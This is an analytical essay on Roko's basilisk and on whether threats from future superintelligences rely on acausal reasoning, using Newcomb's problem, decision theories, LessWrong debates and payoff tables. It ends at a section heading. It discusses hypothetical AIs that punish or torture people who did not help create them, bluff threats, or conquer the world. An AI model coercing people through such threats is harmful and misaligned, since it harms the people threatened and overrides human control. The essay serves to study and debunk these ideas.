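# Do threats from future superintelligences depend on acausal reasoning?

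## What causal and acausal threats are

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human beings in almost every kind of thinking. None exists yet, but some writers argue that one could already threaten people. Someone who expects a future AI to punish everyone who failed to help it has a motive to help now. A user called Roko posted the best-known argument of this kind in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. People usually call such a threat "acausal" because no signal or force can travel from the future AI back to the person it threatens.

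People disagree about whether these threats involve anything acausal. In a later question thread on LessWrong, one user asked for a single strong reason to think that acausal extortion does not work. The user doubted that they could prevent a superintelligence from being created, and feared that it would have an acausal incentive to hurt people who had not made its existence more likely. One commenter saw no essential role for acausal coordination in this scenario. The commenter argued that people deciding whether to build a dangerous AI face an ordinary coordination problem, and that the AI, once it exists, can observe the physical world and act on what it finds. The commenter granted that an agreement not to build the AI would be useless against an abstract agent, meaning a possible mind considered apart from any machine that runs it, but saw no reason to pay attention to one such agent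 among the countless others that anyone could imagine.

Whether a threat is causal or acausal affects what anyone could do about it. If it works by ordinary cause and effect, stopping people from building the AI should remove it, but this may not be enough if it works acausally.

### Threats, credibility and follow-through

In a threat, a threatener intends to make things worse for a target unless the target behaves in a certain way, and wants the expectation of that harm to change the target's behaviour. The threat is credible when the target has good reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. Follow-through means carrying out the threat after the target has refused. Promises have the same structure, except that the target is offered a reward, and follow-through means giving it after the target has complied.

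Once a threat has failed, the person who made it may have little reason to carry it out. Suppose a racketeer demands money from a shopkeeper, who refuses. Burning the shop would use up petrol and risk prison without getting him the money. He burns it anyway because other shopkeepers are watching and he will be back next month. If nobody else were watching and he weren't coming back, he would gain nothing from the fire, and a shopkeeper who knew this would have little reason to believe the threat.

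A future AI is in something like this second position. The people it might punish for not helping to create it will have made their choices before it exists, and nothing it does afterwards can make its creation happen sooner. *Roko's Basilisk*, LessWrong's reference article on the 2010 argument, reports that commenters raised this objection at the time, arguing that an AI that already exists would by default regard the punishment as a waste of resources. The article adds that agents using some decision procedures can still follow through on acausal threats and promises. It is easiest to see how they could do so in a problem that contains no threats.

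### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it widely known in 1969. A chooser may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Earlier, a predictor whose forecasts are right 99% of the time studied the chooser and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the chooser to take both. The predictor has gone by the time the chooser decides.

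| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

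Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking one box is good news about the contents of the opaque box, because 99% of the people who do so find it full. The two expected values are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. With these sums of money, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

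Logical decision theory is a family of rules that includes timeless, functional and updateless decision theory. An agent who follows one of them chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes or predicts that procedure. The predictor worked out, at least roughly, what the chooser's procedure would produce. If the procedure produces "one box", the predictor will have forecast "one box" 99% of the time, so the calculation gives the same result as it does for EDT. The asker's later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, describes the decision process as a logical cause of both the forecast and the choice. This fairly summarizes the view of the theory's supporters, though a supporter of CDT would deny that a "logical cause" is a kind of cause.

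EDT and logical decision theory agree here for different reasons, and they can disagree in other cases. Suppose a gene gives people both a taste for some food and heart disease, while the food itself is harmless. Eating the food is evidence of having the gene, so on a simple reading EDT advises against it, though some defenders of EDT deny that it does. CDT permits eating the food, and so does logical decision theory, since having the gene does not depend on anyone's decision procedure.

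Making both boxes transparent produces a split that matters more for threats. In this version, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. A chooser who follows EDT and sees the million takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does, because leaving the $1,000 gives no new evidence about a box whose contents are already visible. A chooser who follows updateless decision theory leaves the $1,000. This theory evaluates whole policies as if the chooser had not yet looked, and people whose policy is to take both boxes nearly always find the large one empty.

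An AI that knows from the records that a particular person refused to help is like the chooser who can see into the box. Punishing that person would give it no new evidence about what they did. EDT therefore gives the AI no more reason to punish than CDT does, unless punishing is also evidence about other people whose behaviour it has not yet observed. The AI has to choose updatelessly to punish for the sake of that one past refusal, by asking which policy would have had the best results if people had predicted it.

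In this comparison, the AI is the chooser and the human target is the predictor. The asker in the LessWrong thread drew the same parallel, and admitted that a human is a much poorer predictor than the one in Newcomb's problem. The 50.05% threshold is low, but meeting it requires predictions that vary with the AI's decision. A target who expects every AI to punish will be right about those that do and wrong about those that don't. Because this prediction is the same whatever the AI decides, an AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment.

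### Two meanings of "acausal"

The meaning of "acausal" caused trouble in the LessWrong thread. One commenter took it to mean that no information passes between two agents in either direction. A threatener could then know nothing about a particular human being. It would have only general expectations about every thinker that might exist, and any one person would make up less than one part in 10^100 of them. The commenter said that by this standard Newcomb's problem is not acausal, because the predictor has studied the chooser, and that a threat from a superintelligence in our own universe is not acausal either.

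The asker used "acausal" more loosely, for cases where logic links two decisions, whether or not causes link them too. Newcomb's problem counts under this definition, because the choice and the forecast match even though neither affects the other after the predictor has left. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, another question thread on the forum, similarly explains acausal trade as two agents simulating each other to predict what the other will do.

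The same confusion appears in arguments about ordinary behaviour. The LessWrong post *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* gives voting as an example. One vote almost never decides an election, but a voter may reason that people with similar views think in similar ways, so the voter is in a sense deciding for all of them. A reader replied that this is only indirect causation, because officials publish the turnout and future voters respond to it. The post's author doubted that a single vote changes that signal, and pointed out that people recycle without knowing how much their neighbours recycle. Another reader gave the example of politicians who favour a large company because such companies reliably pay well for speeches later, even though the two sides never make an agreement. Someone answered that this is also causal, and works through expectations.

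That last answer seems right, and it applies to threats as well. A politician's expectation of a fee has ordinary causes, such as having seen the company pay others. Acting on a forecast, as people do when they carry an umbrella because they expect rain, does not make behaviour acausal.

A future AI on Earth can be acausal only in the looser sense. What people do today leaves records, which the AI can read once it exists, and it can punish people because of what it reads. The target therefore has a causal influence on the AI. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes the threatener as connected to its target causally as well as logically. The AI has no causal influence in the other direction, because a later punishment cannot alter earlier behaviour. The target's behaviour depends on the target's forecast of the punishment, and it is an open question what, if anything, connects that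 forecast to the AI's actual decision.

A causal route to an outcome consists entirely of ordinary cause and effect. For instance, an engineer might publish a design for an AI that punishes certain people, and then build it. The published design causes the target's fear and the finished machine causes the punishment, so the forecast and the punishment match because they have a common cause. An acausal route includes at least one agent who acts because its decision is logically tied to another agent's decision, with no physical influence between the two.

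### Four questions about any such threat

An argument that a superintelligence threatens people can be causal in one part and acausal in another. A reader can separate the parts by asking why the threatener follows through, why the target complies, how each knows about the other, and whether preventing the threatener's existence ends the threat.

Acausal reasoning is essential to an answer if the conclusion fails without it and no causal step can replace it. One can test this by replacing the agent who reasons acausally with one who has the same goals and information but follows CDT. If the conclusion no longer holds, the next step is to look for a causal factor that would restore it, such as a reputation worth protecting. This factor is often an additional assumption, and it may be less plausible than the acausal reasoning it replaces. It also matters whether acausal reasoning influenced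 the agent's choice at all. A reader of the post on voting proposed that coordination is acausal only if someone accurately modelled how things would differ had they chosen differently, and this modelling affected their choice. Many people vote out of habit, and that remains their reason even if a decision theorist can give another justification for voting.

**Why the threatener follows through.** Suppose a target's help is worth *G* to the AI, and the AI loses *k* by punishing one person who refused. Suppose also that a fraction *p₀* of people would help an AI that never punishes, and a larger fraction *p₁* would help one whose policy is to punish. Per person, the AI gains (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *G* from the policy and loses (1 − *p₁*) × *k*. If *G* is 100, *k* is 5, and the policy raises the share of helpers from 10% to 30%, the AI gains 20 and loses 3.5. An AI that follows CDT and comes into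 existence after everyone has decided gains nothing by punishing, because the share of helpers is already fixed, and it would still lose *k* for each person it punished.

An AI could also have causal reasons to carry out a threat, without any acausal reasoning. It might want a reputation for keeping its threats because it expects to deal with other agents later. It might value punishment for its own sake, or its builders might have designed it to punish. A human racketeer can also commit himself in advance by paying a partner to start the fire whatever happens. An AI that does not exist yet cannot commit itself, but its builders could do so on its behalf.

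**Why the target complies.** Let *c* be what the target loses by complying, *H* the harm of being punished, and *d* the amount by which complying lowers the probability of punishment. Complying is worthwhile when *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. If the AI will read records of what people did, then *d* is an ordinary causal quantity, like the amount by which paying taxes lowers the chance of a fine. A target who follows CDT and believes that the AI will punish therefore has a reason to comply, even if the AI's reason for punishing is entirely acausal. Acausal reasoning becomes essential for the target when the threatener has no physical means of learning what the target did.

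The size of *d* is a separate question, and estimates in the LessWrong thread differed enormously. The asker thought that responding to the threat changed the probability of a significant outcome by more than one in a thousand, perhaps more than one in a hundred. A commenter put the chance of such a punishment closer to one in ten billion. Among other unlikely things, enough information about a person's brain would have to survive for the AI to reconstruct the person, and the AI would have to have no better use for its resources. Neither estimate is based on data, but the commenter at least listed what would have to happen.

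Acausal reasoning can also give a target a reason to refuse. If threateners choose their targets by predicting who will give in, there is less point in threatening an agent who would not. *Roko's Basilisk* makes a related point when it warns that an agent's ability to follow through on acausal threats does not mean others can blackmail it. Removing the acausal reasoning from a case may therefore remove part of the target's defence as well as part of the threat.

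**How the AI and its target know about each other.** A future AI on Earth can learn about its target from records. The target must forecast the AI, but can use ordinary evidence about what its developers intend and how earlier systems behave. Agents with no physical contact need some other source of knowledge. *Acausal Trade*, a LessWrong reference article, suggests that one superintelligence might infer that others exist because greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on how such agents might reach agreements, argues that they would not have to simulate each other in full, because it would be more efficient to write out arguments or formal proofs about each other. This would also avoid an endless regress of simulations inside simulations.

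It is much more doubtful that a human can know enough about a superintelligence, and this is the weakest point of an acausal threat against a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, holds that the target would need a detailed model of the AI to be sure that its decision depended on the same reasoning as the target's own. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that most of the AI's mind has no bearing on the decision to punish, and that the part that matters is a short argument anyone can follow. This assumes that the AI's real decision depends on that argument, which the target cannot check. If people would help an AI merely because they feared it, the AI would do better still to take the help and not punish anyone. Raemon, another LessWrong writer, concluded in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that such extortion "really just doesn't work on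 humans". By contrast, the target of a causal threat needs only some evidence that the AI will punish, and need not share any reasoning with it.

If the target fears only harm that a physical AI would inflict after someone builds it, then ensuring that nobody builds it ends the threat. Prevention may still fail for causal reasons, for example because a rival laboratory goes ahead. A stronger claim is that the threat would survive even if no one on Earth ever built the AI. When the threatener is an abstract agent, this claim requires acausal reasoning, because something that no machine runs cannot read a record or touch anyone. The asker did not rely on this claim. They expected that someone would build the AI, and wanted to influence its incentives because they could not prevent its arrival. The commenter replied that a person with no influence over whether such an AI comes to exist has no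 influence over its acausal incentives either. This goes too far if the AI reads records, because people who cannot stop its construction can still affect what it finds in them, although they would do so by ordinary cause and effect.

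## Roko's 2010 argument: a benevolent AI that punishes those who did not help

Roko's argument grew out of a complaint about charity. On 22 July 2010, in *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden*, he wrote that markets pay people for being useful to strangers, while nothing comparable rewards people who give large sums to the most effective charities. Such a gift helps a vast number of people by a tiny amount each, and they ignore the donor. The donor's family and friends lose enough to notice, and may make the donor suffer for it. Roko mentioned someone important in the movement to reduce existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) whose partner had pressed them to be less involved.

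The next day he offered a solution in a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". People now call its argument Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, but RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, reproduces the central passage in its article *Roko's Basilisk*.

### How the argument works

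The AI in Roko's post is benevolent. Its design follows coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on that. Roko expected such an AI to reason as a utilitarian, adding up benefits and harms across everyone and choosing the best total. He also assumed that it would be a singleton, an AI so powerful that nobody could oppose it.

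A benevolent AI would wish it had existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them. It might also have prevented wars and famines, or a catastrophe that killed everyone before its builders could finish. Roko was then an intern at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to create such an AI and relied on donations. Larger donations might lead to the AI being built sooner, or make it more likely to be built at all.

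A threat could raise those donations. Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted" to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risks and did not give "100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them. The threat covered only these people because someone who had never heard of the risks could not respond to it. Roko recognized that the result would be perverse, since people who ignored the danger would enjoy the world the AI made, while perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to reduce it would suffer. He also thought that giving more out of fear would make the AI more likely to want to punish that donor, presumably because it would show that the threat was working.

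The punishment comes too late to raise any donations, so the argument needs a reason for the AI to carry it out. Roko borrowed one from timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had proposed and which gives an unusual answer to the prisoner's dilemma. In this problem, two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player earns more by defecting, so two followers of causal decision theory (CDT) defect and get $1 each. Two players who know that they both follow timeless decision theory reason that they will make the same choice, so they compare $10 with $1 and both cooperate.

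This reasoning applies even if the players never meet or live at different times. Roko applied it to a person alive today and a future AI. If the person can work out what the AI's decision procedure will produce, then in deciding whether to punish, the AI also determines what the person expected, much as the chooser's procedure determines the forecast in Newcomb's problem. This gives the AI a reason to carry out the punishment that an AI following CDT lacks.

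Only the AI has to reason acausally, because a donor who already expects punishment has an ordinary causal reason to give. Some retellings present the argument as dangerous only to people who accept timeless decision theory, which confuses the donor's reasoning with the AI's.

The "trick" in the title was a cheap way to escape the punishment. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Roko suggested that a donor could firmly decide to give away any lottery winnings and then buy a ticket, so that in some branch the donor would give a fortune. This does not seem to help anyone, since a $1 ticket with one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million produces an expected donation of 50 cents, less than donating the dollar directly.

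### An argument against building such an AI

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that would make this threat. He did not want people to obey it. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger points to an exchange in the original comments. A commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" to the gates of the Singularity Institute rather than more money. Roko agreed, said he was on the mob's side, and proposed replacing coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people who work on existential risk.

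According to Bensinger, later writers confused Roko's conditional claim with an argument that starts from it. Roko claimed that if people build this AI, it will punish donors who gave too little. Someone who accepts this can conclude either that people should not build the AI or that they should give more themselves. RationalWiki's *Roko's Basilisk* takes the argument in the second way and compares it to Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the possible rewards and punishments are so great. Bensinger complains that writers who repeat this never cite anyone who used the argument to raise money. The RationalWiki article also quotes Roko's proposal to change the AI's goal, which leaves little to dispute about his own intentions.

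Roko's remedy works by ordinary cause and effect. His AI can hurt people only if someone builds it, so choosing another design removes the threat. Yudkowsky similarly said that if he had ever expected one of his designs to torture people, he would have built a different AI. He put the probability that a benevolent AI would do this at about zero. That seems right for an AI that acted on what people would want on reflection, because few people want anyone tortured for giving too little to charity. But the threat does not depend on the AI's benevolence, since an AI with almost any goal could achieve more of that goal by existing sooner. Yudkowsky has explained that he was worried about this wider class of arguments when he reacted to the post.

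Bensinger reports that other LessWrong users promptly rejected Roko's argument, both as a reason to oppose work on AI safety and as a reason to support it. RationalWiki describes some commenters who were alarmed and complained that merely reading the post had made the AI more likely to punish them. Yudkowsky deleted the thread, so it is hard to say how many felt this way. Even RationalWiki concedes that neither he nor LessWrong presents the argument as true.

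Yudkowsky's angry reply helped to make the argument famous. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, dates the reply to 24 July 2010. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused some readers psychological harm. He deleted it, which he later called a huge mistake, and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. Frightened newcomers were still posting about the basilisk roughly once a month when Raemon wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. In Raemon's experience, further explanation seldom reassures them. Raemon suggests talking to a friend or a therapist instead, but calls this a first guess.

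### What the AI gains by punishing

Suppose that the AI loses 1 unit of whatever it values by punishing one person who refused to help. Suppose also that a policy of punishing, if this person had foreseen it, would have raised the chance of an outcome worth 10,000 units by 0.001. The outcome might be the AI existing a few years earlier. The policy's expected gain is then 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units. The AI would lose the 1 unit only if the person refused, but subtracting it in full keeps the calculation simple. Judged in advance, the policy has a net expected gain of 9 units.

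The calculation changes once the AI exists. The person has already refused, and the outcome worth 10,000 units has either come about or not. Punishing now cannot add any part of the 0.001. It is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so an AI that follows CDT does nothing. Someone who foresees this will not expect such an AI to punish, so the policy would not have raised any donations.

Yudkowsky called this objection the most blatant obstacle to Roko's argument, in a 2014 statement reproduced in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, but he did not think it settled the matter. Many people who study decision theory deny that rational players must always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, and he noted that most of their reasons also weaken the objection. For instance, an AI using updateless decision theory sets aside its knowledge that the person has refused. It compares the two policies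 as they looked at the start, 9 against 0, and accepts the loss of 1 unit.

A reader of Raemon's post asked why making its own creation slightly more likely would not be reason enough for the AI to punish. By the time the AI can act, it already exists, so punishing anyone cannot have that effect. It can count the 10 units only by reasoning acausally, treating its present decision as settling what the person expected years before.

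In the argument as Roko gave it, the AI needs acausal reasoning to have a reason to carry out its threat, because the causal alternatives don't work. Roko's word "precommitted" suggests an ordinary commitment, like that of the racketeer who pays a partner in advance to start the fire. But only the AI's builders could make such a commitment before the AI exists, and the builders in Roko's story wanted a benevolent AI and never asked for punishments. A reputation for keeping threats would be of little use to a singleton, since it has no rivals. The AI might punish people to frighten others into obeying it later, but that motive would have nothing to do with its own creation.

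### Refusal as a policy

The gain of 10 units also depends on how people respond. The table shows how the AI's result from a real policy of punishing varies with the policy's effect on one person's behaviour.

| Person's response to the policy | Change in the chance of the outcome | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the AI | +0.001 | 10 | 9 |
| Ignores the threat | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Works against the AI | −0.001 | −10 | −11 |

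The policy breaks even when it raises the chance by 0.0001, a tenth of the original figure. Punishing people who ignore such threats uses 1 unit and gains the AI nothing, so even an AI that follows updateless decision theory has no reason to do it. The last row describes the mob with pitchforks, which includes Roko himself because the threat made him want to stop the AI.

In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky told readers, as a general rule, to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and to ignore acausal blackmail. He later wrote that under decision theories like his, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats". The reasoning resembles the AI's own. A person who is sure that the AI will punish may do better by giving in on that occasion, but threats are worth making only because some people have a policy of giving in. Someone who follows a logical decision theory chooses the policy that has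 the best results when threateners can predict it, and accepts the risk of occasional punishment in return for fewer threats.

Refusing only some of the time can be enough to make a threat unprofitable. In an example from Yudkowsky, two players can divide $10 if they agree on the shares, and otherwise get nothing. One player thinks $5 each is fair, but the other insists on $6. Yudkowsky advises the first player to agree slightly less than five times in six. The other player then earns slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, and so gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share. By the same logic, a person who gave in to Roko's AI less than one time in ten would leave it with a loss.

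The case for refusal is weaker when the AI applies a single policy to everyone. Suppose one person in five gives in to the threat and the other four ignore it. For every five people, the AI gains 10 units and loses 5, so it still benefits overall while punishing people it could never have influenced. An AI that can tell the two groups apart does better, because sparing the four who would have refused anyway saves 4 units and loses nothing. Refusal therefore protects people best against an AI that knows a lot about them.

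There is also a dispute about which side adapts to the other. Steady refusal makes punishment pointless if the AI chooses its policy in light of how people respond, but brings on the punishment if the AI has fixed its policy regardless. Each side would therefore like to fix its policy first and leave the other to adjust, a contest known as a commitment race. Yudkowsky admitted in 2010 that nobody had yet proved his rule about blackmail from a finished version of timeless decision theory, and nobody has proved that agents who follow the theory would give in either. But the AI Roko described punishes because it expects the threat to bring in donations, so it would not punish regardless of how people respond.

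### Bluffing

The calculation so far assumes that the person's expectation follows what the AI will really do. Without that assumption, the best result for the AI is that people believe the threat and help, and it then saves itself the effort of punishing anyone. Yudkowsky describes this as defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, in which the person cooperates by helping and the AI cooperates by carrying out the punishments it threatened. A person would need to know a great deal about how the AI decides before being confident that it would not defect.

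Let *q₁* be the probability that the person gives to punishment if the AI really would punish, and *q₀* the probability they give to it if the AI would not. Suppose that the person's help grows in proportion to this probability, so that complete certainty of punishment is worth the full 10 units to the AI. Compared with an AI that never punishes, one that does punish gains:

10 × (*q₁* − *q₀*) − 1

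Someone who has read about Roko's argument might give punishment a probability of 30%, whatever the AI is like, so *q₁* and *q₀* are both 0.3. The AI gets 3 units of help from this person's fear whether or not it punishes, and it would only lose 1 unit by punishing. Someone with more insight into the AI might give a probability of 30% when it would punish and 5% when it would not. Punishing would then be worth 10 × 0.25 − 1 = 1.5 units. It breaks even when the two probabilities differ by 0.1.

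Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Raemon agrees that vaguely imagining a future AI is nothing like simulating it in enough detail to make a conditional deal, and guesses that such a simulation would take at least a planet-sized brain. Nobody has calculated that figure, but the objection doesn't depend on it. It depends only on whether a person would have expected something different from the AI if the AI had been going to decide differently.

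### Whether a rough model is enough

The asker in the LessWrong thread replied that the target only needs to follow the short reasoning behind the decision to punish. The calculation supports part of this reply. The required difference of 0.1 between *q₁* and *q₀* is far from perfect prediction, and it shrinks as the stakes grow. If the outcome were worth 1,000,000 units, the full gain would be 1,000 and a difference of 0.001 would be enough.

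Andrew Critch's case for replacing simulations with proofs, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes, draws on a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Write □*x* for "*x* is provable". The lemma says that if □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then *x* is provable as well. The proof takes six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true whatever *x* is.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), which follows from line 1.
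3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, the assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because line 4 is provable.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Let *x* be "both agents cooperate", and suppose each agent's rule is to cooperate if it can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. Line 3 then follows from their rules, and both cooperate without either needing to run a copy of the other.

The proof is short, but the agents must first establish line 3, which depends on the decision rules they actually follow. For a threat, *x* would be something like "the AI punishes refusal and the person gives in". The person would have to know that the AI's actual decision rule had the right form. The person's own rule would also need the right form, and nobody could prove line 3 about someone who ignores threats.

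The asker's reasoning has the same limitation. An argument that some AI would gain by punishing is the same whether the AI people eventually build accepts or rejects it. Someone who finds it convincing may raise both *q₁* and *q₀* from zero to 0.3, but the difference between them stays at zero, so larger stakes do not help. The reply would have to show that the AI's actual decision depends on this argument, that the person would have noticed if it did not, and that frightened people help the AI more often than they try to stop it.

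Two AIs that could read each other's code would be much better able to meet these conditions. One reader of Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably fails, but was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed", when this defence would no longer apply.

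## An AI built to punish people who did not help build it

Roko's AI has to reason acausally because its builders never asked it to punish anyone. Suppose instead that some people build an AI to reward those who helped build it and punish those who did not. This involves only ordinary cause and effect, since the AI uses bank transfers, employment records and old messages to find out who helped, and then acts as its builders intended.

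xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* (2014) is a comic strip about people who keep a superintelligent AI in a box. In a joke in its hover text, which explain xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* reproduces, someone claims to be working on an AI that will torment everyone who failed to make fun of the people who worry about Roko's basilisk. An AI would have no reason of its own to care whether people had made fun of them, and would punish those who hadn't only because somebody had built it to.

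### The shareholder analogy

LessWrong users discussed the strip in a thread called *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One suggested making the subject more cheerful by imagining an AI that rewards people for doing what it wants. A user called FiftyTwo asked what incentive the AI would have to reward people once they had helped. TobyBartels answered that people will help if they have good reason to expect the reward, and that they cannot have good reason unless the AI really gives it. But good evidence sometimes points to something false, so people could have good reason to expect a reward that the AI never gives.

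Another user, DanArmak, did not see what was acausal about this. If someone buys shares in a company that builds an AI, and the AI then works for the company, the investor profits later because they paid earlier. DanArmak then imagined an AI that was likely to conquer the world and give all wealth to its builders. Anyone who expected this would want to be one of the builders for ordinary expected-value reasons, and would want it even more if the AI tortured everyone else.

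JoshuaFox replied that shareholders can count on their money because courts enforce their rights. Nothing similar would force a future AI to repay its builders, and once it existed, it would gain nothing by doing so. A friendly AI might prefer to share its efforts equally among all of humanity. JoshuaFox therefore thought that any reason for repayment had to come from acausal trade.

DanArmak answered that people would not be building "just any AI". They would design it to reward its builders, just as they design any tool to do some things and not others. Likewise, the builders of an AI that punishes non-builders know it will do so because they are designing it that way, and they are building it because they fear that someone else will build one first. DanArmak had no strong reason to think that anyone would build such an AI, but asked what the acausal argument added to this simpler one.

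Acausal reasoning adds nothing to the threat from an AI built to punish people who did not help build it. JoshuaFox's objection that punishing people wastes resources applies to an AI with other goals. If punishing non-builders is one of the AI's goals, each punishment achieves something it values, even though it cannot affect the AI's own creation. Unlike DanArmak's argument, the acausal argument covers cases where the builders never intended any punishment and the AI comes up with the idea itself.

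The analogy with shares breaks down in two ways. A court can hold a company to its obligations to shareholders, but nobody could enforce the obligations of an AI that had conquered the world, so it would have to be designed to keep them. Companies also don't punish people who declined to invest.

The commenter in the later LessWrong thread on acausal extortion who saw no essential role for acausal coordination had a similar AI in mind. The story would work the same way if every agent followed causal decision theory (CDT), because the targets fear a punishment that their own behaviour will cause, the builders want help, and the AI pursues its goals.

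### Commitment by design

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who make such threats must give up some of their freedom to back down if they want to be believed. An army can do this by burning the bridge behind it, which shows the enemy that it cannot retreat. People can also hand the decision to someone who will want to carry out the threat. Schelling gave the example of extortionists who employ thugs and sadists, since nobody doubts that a sadist will carry out a threat that a more calculating employer might find pointless.

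An AI that wants to punish people has the same role for its builders as the sadist. Jiro made a related point about terrorists in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. An ideology or a mental defect that leads them to act irrationally can work like a commitment, because others know they will do what a rational person would not.

Here the threat comes from the builders, who want money and labour, rather than from the AI, which in Roko's argument wants to exist sooner. The builders live at the same time as the people they are threatening and, unlike Roko's AI, can commit themselves in advance.

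The builders' commitment still has to meet two conditions. People must hear about it before they decide whether to help, because a secret threat cannot influence them. It must also be hard to reverse. Once the builders have collected the money, they may prefer to remove the punishment from the design, and a donor who suspects this has less reason to pay. The builders could make the punishment harder to remove by giving copies of the code to many people who would all have to agree to any change. But this would make mistakes equally hard to correct, which is dangerous in a machine designed to hurt people.

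Mistakes are likely, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence an exact goal. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) doubts that researchers understand even fairly simple decision-making systems much better than they did in 2020. He is also not sure that anyone clearly anticipated several recent safety failures in leading AI models. An AI that punished the wrong people, or everybody, would be no use as a threat. Builders who could control an AI's goals precisely enough to spare themselves could also build one that harmed no one.

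### The game between builders

DanArmak's builders act out of fear that someone else will build the AI first. Whether this fear is reasonable depends on what each expects the others to do, as a two-player game can show. Each player can build an extortion AI or refrain. A player who builds loses 1 and is not punished, even if the other also builds. A player who refrains loses 10 if the other builds and nothing otherwise. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell lists the first player's result first.

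| | Second player refrains | Second player builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player refrains | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| First player builds | −1, −10 | −1, −1 |

The first player does better by refraining if the second refrains (0 rather than −1), and by building if the second builds (−1 rather than −10). The game therefore has two stable equilibria, one in which neither player builds and one in which both do. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. (There is also an unstable equilibrium in which each builds with a probability of exactly 0.1.) Both players prefer the outcome in which neither builds. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

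Let *q* be the probability that the other player builds. A player who builds loses 1 whatever the other does, and a player who refrains loses 10 × *q* on average, so building is better when *q* is above 0.1. A player with no idea what the other will do, who therefore sets *q* at 0.5, would build. The good outcome, in which neither builds, is an equilibrium, but each player will stay in it only if they are over 90% sure that the other will refrain.

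In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a user called wedrifid pointed out that refusing blackmail may not protect a person, because other people can build the AI anyway. Suppose that ten other people could each build it alone, and that they decide independently. If each has a 1.1% chance of building it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.989^10, or about 10.5%, which is enough to make building it worthwhile.

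Most people could not build a superintelligence and can only decide whether to contribute. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a blog post that also describes an AI searching historical records, calculates when contributing pays. Let *p* be the probability that the AI comes into existence, *c* the cost of helping, *R* the reward for helpers and *P* the punishment for others. Helping is worth *pR* − *c* and refusing is worth −*pP*, so helping is better when:

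*p*(*R* + *P*) > *c*

With no reward, a punishment of 10 and a cost of 1, this formula gives the same threshold of 0.1. It treats *p* as fixed, which is reasonable for one donor among millions. But according to the post, the more people believe the AI is inevitable, the more of them will help, and the more likely it becomes. A large population can therefore reach either outcome of the two-player game, depending on what people believe about each other.

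According to the post, the argument also requires people to be remarkably selfish. If a player in the two-person game instead cares about the other's losses as much as their own, building when the other refrains counts as a loss of 11, and the player should build only if *q* is above 0.55. If the player also cares equally about a hundred bystanders, who would each lose 10 if anyone built the AI, the threshold rises to about 0.99.

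The threshold also depends on how accurately the AI judges from the record who helped build it. Suppose it wrongly punishes one builder in ten and overlooks one non-builder in ten. A builder then expects to lose 2, which includes the risk of being punished by mistake, since building makes the AI certain to exist. A non-builder expects to lose 9 × *q*, so building is the better choice only when *q* is above 0.22.

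### When it becomes a prisoner's dilemma

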